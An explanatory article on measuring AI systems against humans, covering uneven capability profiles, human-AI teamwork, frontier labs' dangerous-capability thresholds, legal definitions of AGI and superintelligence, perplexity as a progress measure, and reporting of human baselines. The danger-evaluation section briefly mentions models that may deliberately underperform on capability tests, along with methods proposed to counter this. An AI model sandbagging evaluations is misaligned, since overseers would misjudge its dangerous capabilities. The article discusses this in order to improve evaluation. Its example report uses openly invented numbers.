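The researchers used the geometric mean to get one suitability score per activity. It is one of the generalised means that Fourati applied to the AGI score. The choice of mean can change which system looks better. Suppose an activity depends equally on knowledge and planning. The uneven system below has the average estimates from the table, 5.59 for knowledge and 1.99 for planning, and an invented even system has 3.5 for both.

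| Rule | Uneven system | Even system |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (of the values before taking logarithms) | 4.92 | 3.5 |
| Geometric mean | 3.79 | 3.5 |
| Weakest ability | 1.99 | 3.5 |

A company that wants to replace the worker should probably choose the even system, because nobody would be there to do the planning. If the worker stays and does the planning, the uneven system's knowledge is worth more. The rule hardly mattered in the study, where Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed first for 17 of the 18 activities under every setting and lost first place in administration only when strengths counted most.

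The study can't show whether any of the models is good enough to replace someone, because employees rated how important each ability was, not how much of it their work demanded, and they didn't take the tests. Prunty and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to choose which applications to try out, and propose testing workers on the same scales. They also tested the models without a harness, such as a program that records where things are, which could make up for a model's poor tracking of unseen objects.

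### People and systems working together

Comparing a worker with a system also leaves out how well the two would do together. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should measure how much more a person can achieve with an AI system, as well as whether the system can do the task alone. They would measure the quality and speed of the work, what the person learns, how hard the person has to concentrate, and whether the person relies on the system when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong.

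People sometimes get better results working with a less accurate system. Suppose model X gets 85 of 100 cases right, and nobody can predict its errors. Model Y gets 80 right, but all its errors are in one recognisable type of case, and a person can get 15 of those 20 right. If the person handles those cases, the pair gets 95 right. With X, the person doesn't know which answers to check, so the pair may stay close to 85. Kulveit and colleagues cite research in which raising a model's accuracy made the team less effective for this reason.

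The evidence on human-AI teams is mixed. In one cited study, people and AI together judged the quality of medical evidence with 89% to 96% accuracy on systematic reviews, better than either alone. Other researchers found that an AI teammate often reduced coordination and trust. Consultants also did worse on the strategy task with GPT-4 than without it.

Team tests are slow and expensive, so Kulveit and colleagues would use them mainly for systems close to release. They would use tests of the system alone for quick screening, and tests with simulated people for the stage in between. Simulated people are a doubtful substitute, because they probably get tired and make biased judgements less often than real people.

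Kulveit and colleagues also believe that solo tests push developers towards replacing workers. That is plausible, but harder to check than their point about missing information. A company that plans to keep its staff learns little from a solo score about how much the AI will help them.

### Judging danger

Tests for dangerous capabilities often measure a person and an AI system working together too, since the worry is what a malicious person could do with the system's help. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds called High and Critical in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development.

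In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the subject. Evaluators can measure this help with what *STREAM (ChemBio)* calls a human uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search.

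Fixing the baseline year matters because, if the baseline moved every year, each model in a long series might add too little to count. Suppose novices succeed at a harmless substitute task 5% of the time with the tools of 2021, 15% with last year's model and 25% with the new one. The new model adds 20 points to the 2021 result but only 10 to last year's.

An uneven system can easily reach this threshold, because the novice can supply abilities that the system lacks, such as hands or a memory of yesterday's work. An average over many abilities could therefore hide the danger. The test must also bring out the system's best performance. A model that refuses dangerous questions may get a low score even though it could answer them, so STREAM asks developers to state which safeguards were active. For models that might deliberately underperform, OpenAI proposes using either methods that overcome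 the underperformance or a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

One way for a model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems without human intervention. The threshold doesn't mention human performance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, names Astra as the first model at this level. Astra was slightly behind Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's software engineering index, but this didn't affect the decision. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company was revising the framework in August, so the wording may change.

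The thresholds for self-improvement rely more on comparisons with people. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it can, for several months, produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024. OpenAI's example is four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024.

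The other two companies also compared systems with their own staff in their 2025 policies. One of Anthropic's thresholds, in a policy it has since revised, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds was the ability to fully automate, at a similar cost, the work of any Google team that improves AI.

| Threshold | Comparison | Could an uneven system reach it? |
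|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Novice with the tools of 2021 | Yes, if the novice can fill the gaps |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | None | Yes, if the gaps don't affect hacking |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, High | Mid-career assistant | Yes, if strengths make up for weaknesses |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical, by ability | Superhuman research scientist | Only if the gaps don't affect research |
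| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical, by speed | Progress in 2024 | Yes, if people fill the gaps |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Entry-level researcher | No, if the job needs a missing ability |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Any Google AI research team | No, if any team needs a missing ability |

A system that writes and runs experiments a hundred times faster than people but chooses them badly might never fully automate a researcher's job. With people choosing the experiments, it could still speed up research fivefold. This system would not meet thresholds based on full automation. OpenAI's measure of speed would detect it, but only after research had begun to accelerate.

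### Legal and contractual definitions

Under OpenAI's charter, a system counts as AGI if it is "highly autonomous" and does better than humans at most work that has economic value. Whether an uneven system qualifies depends on whether we measure work by hours or by wages. Suppose office jobs make up 40% of working hours and 60% of wages, and a highly autonomous system outperforms people at nine-tenths of the work in every office job but at nothing else. That work accounts for 36% of all hours and about 54% of all wages, so the system qualifies only if we measure by wages.

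| What "most" refers to | Share on which the system outperforms people | AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Work, weighted by wages | 54% | Yes |
| Work, weighted by hours | 36% | No |
| Whole jobs | 0% | No |

The words "highly autonomous" favour counting whole jobs, but the definition doesn't specify this or which humans to compare with. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that economic definitions can't be used to reach a verdict without evidence that systems are actually substituting for labour. The paper tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on levels of ability, psychological profiles or learning efficiency. One person did all the scoring, and the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025,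 so the verdicts may be out of date, though the definitions would still measure different things.

Lawmakers have used similar wording for superintelligence. A bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 defines it partly as matching or exceeding human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks. This criterion is much weaker than superhuman performance because a system only has to match humans, and it can fall short of them in some domains. The definition also requires the system to work autonomously for long periods, which could exclude one with poor long-term memory.

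OpenAI has used a stricter comparison. In a passage quoted by europe.pub, it describes AI "outperforming the smartest humans even when they are assisted by AI". If those people can use the same system, they can match it by accepting its answers. The system can outperform them only if their changes make its work worse or if they have a weaker assistant.

The European Union's AI Act defines its strictest class of general-purpose models by comparing their capabilities with those of the most advanced models, rather than with those of humans. It also presumes that a model belongs in the class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Regulators can apply this threshold without knowing anything about the model's strengths and weaknesses, but it doesn't directly measure what the model can do.

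### Tracking progress

Single benchmarks saturate. The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons last longer, but only while someone keeps supplying harder tasks. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes perplexity, a measure that needs only text. He wants developers to compare models by it and use it in shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text it hasn't seen. If the model gives the correct tokens probabilities p₁ to p_N, the log-perplexity is

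L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Lower perplexity is better. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that OpenAI measures perplexity on its own internal source code. The values below come from *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026). The last column is calculated using the geometric mean, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Average probability given to the correct token |
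|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

This perplexity scale can't saturate the way a test does, though it has a floor somewhere above zero, because even a perfect model couldn't always guess what a programmer named a variable. Its main weakness is that it misses improvements made after the basic training. Letting a model reason before it answers doesn't lower its perplexity, and neither does a better harness, so the scale wouldn't register GPT-6 Astra's large gain on ARC-AGI-3 from a change of harness. Two models with equal perplexity on code could also differ greatly in their ability at biology.

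Perplexity also fits awkwardly with OpenAI's next proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, published eight days later, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, notes that these limits would be "evolving" and considers them no limits at all. Perplexity could show that one model predicts text better than another, but not how far either is ahead of people. Testing people on the same task wouldn't help much, because guessing the next piece of a program is not a skill anyone needs. Regulators would have to link perplexity to separate tests of what models and people can do, and recheck the link whenever training methods changed.

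### Informing the public

Public claims often don't name a reference group that readers could check. Rediff (2025), for example, reported that some systems could already outperform "the smartest humans" in some of the most challenging intellectual tasks. Readers can't tell from this claim who those people were or how the systems did on easier tasks.

STREAM offers a way to make such claims checkable. It draws on consultations with 23 experts and was written for chemical and biological tests, but much of its checklist applies to any subject. The checklist covers details of the human baseline, the exact model version, the number of runs, uncertainty, results under other conditions, and what evidence would overturn the conclusion. A short report on the invented system from the first section could begin with the scores. The numbers of people and most of the details in it are also invented.

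| Test | System, with 95% margin | Middle 80% of people | Median person | Best person tested | System's percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long multiplication | 99% ± 0.2 | 25% to 88% | 60% | 97% | Above all 1,000 |
| Simple reading | 92% ± 0.5 | 82% to 99% | 95% | 100% | 35th ± 3 |
| Olympiad problems | 40% ± 1 | 0% to 12% | 2% | 90% | 98th ± 1 |

The rest of the report would explain where the scores came from and how far to trust them.

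| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Version 1.0, three runs on 10,000 questions per test |
| Harness | Text only, with no calculator, code or search |
| Other conditions | With code, 100% in multiplication and 46% on the olympiad; no change in reading |
| People | Representative sample of 1,000 educated adults, with the same tools and 100 questions per test |
| Weakest result | Working out whom a pronoun refers to: 61%, against 94% for the median person |
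| Conclusion | Not reliable enough to act on written instructions without supervision |
| What would change the conclusion | At least 94% on new pronoun questions, and a successful trial at work |

The system's poor reading score is mostly due to pronoun questions, where it does worst. If these make up a tenth of the test, the system gets about 95% of the other questions right, which equals the median person's score on the whole test. An employer might use it for texts with few pronouns, or have someone check its work on other texts.

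Nobody in the sample beat the system at multiplication, but with only 1,000 people tested, as many as three adults in a thousand could still be better at it. A newspaper could safely write that the system multiplied long numbers more accurately than all 1,000 educated adults who took the test, and that about two-thirds of them read simple texts better than it did.
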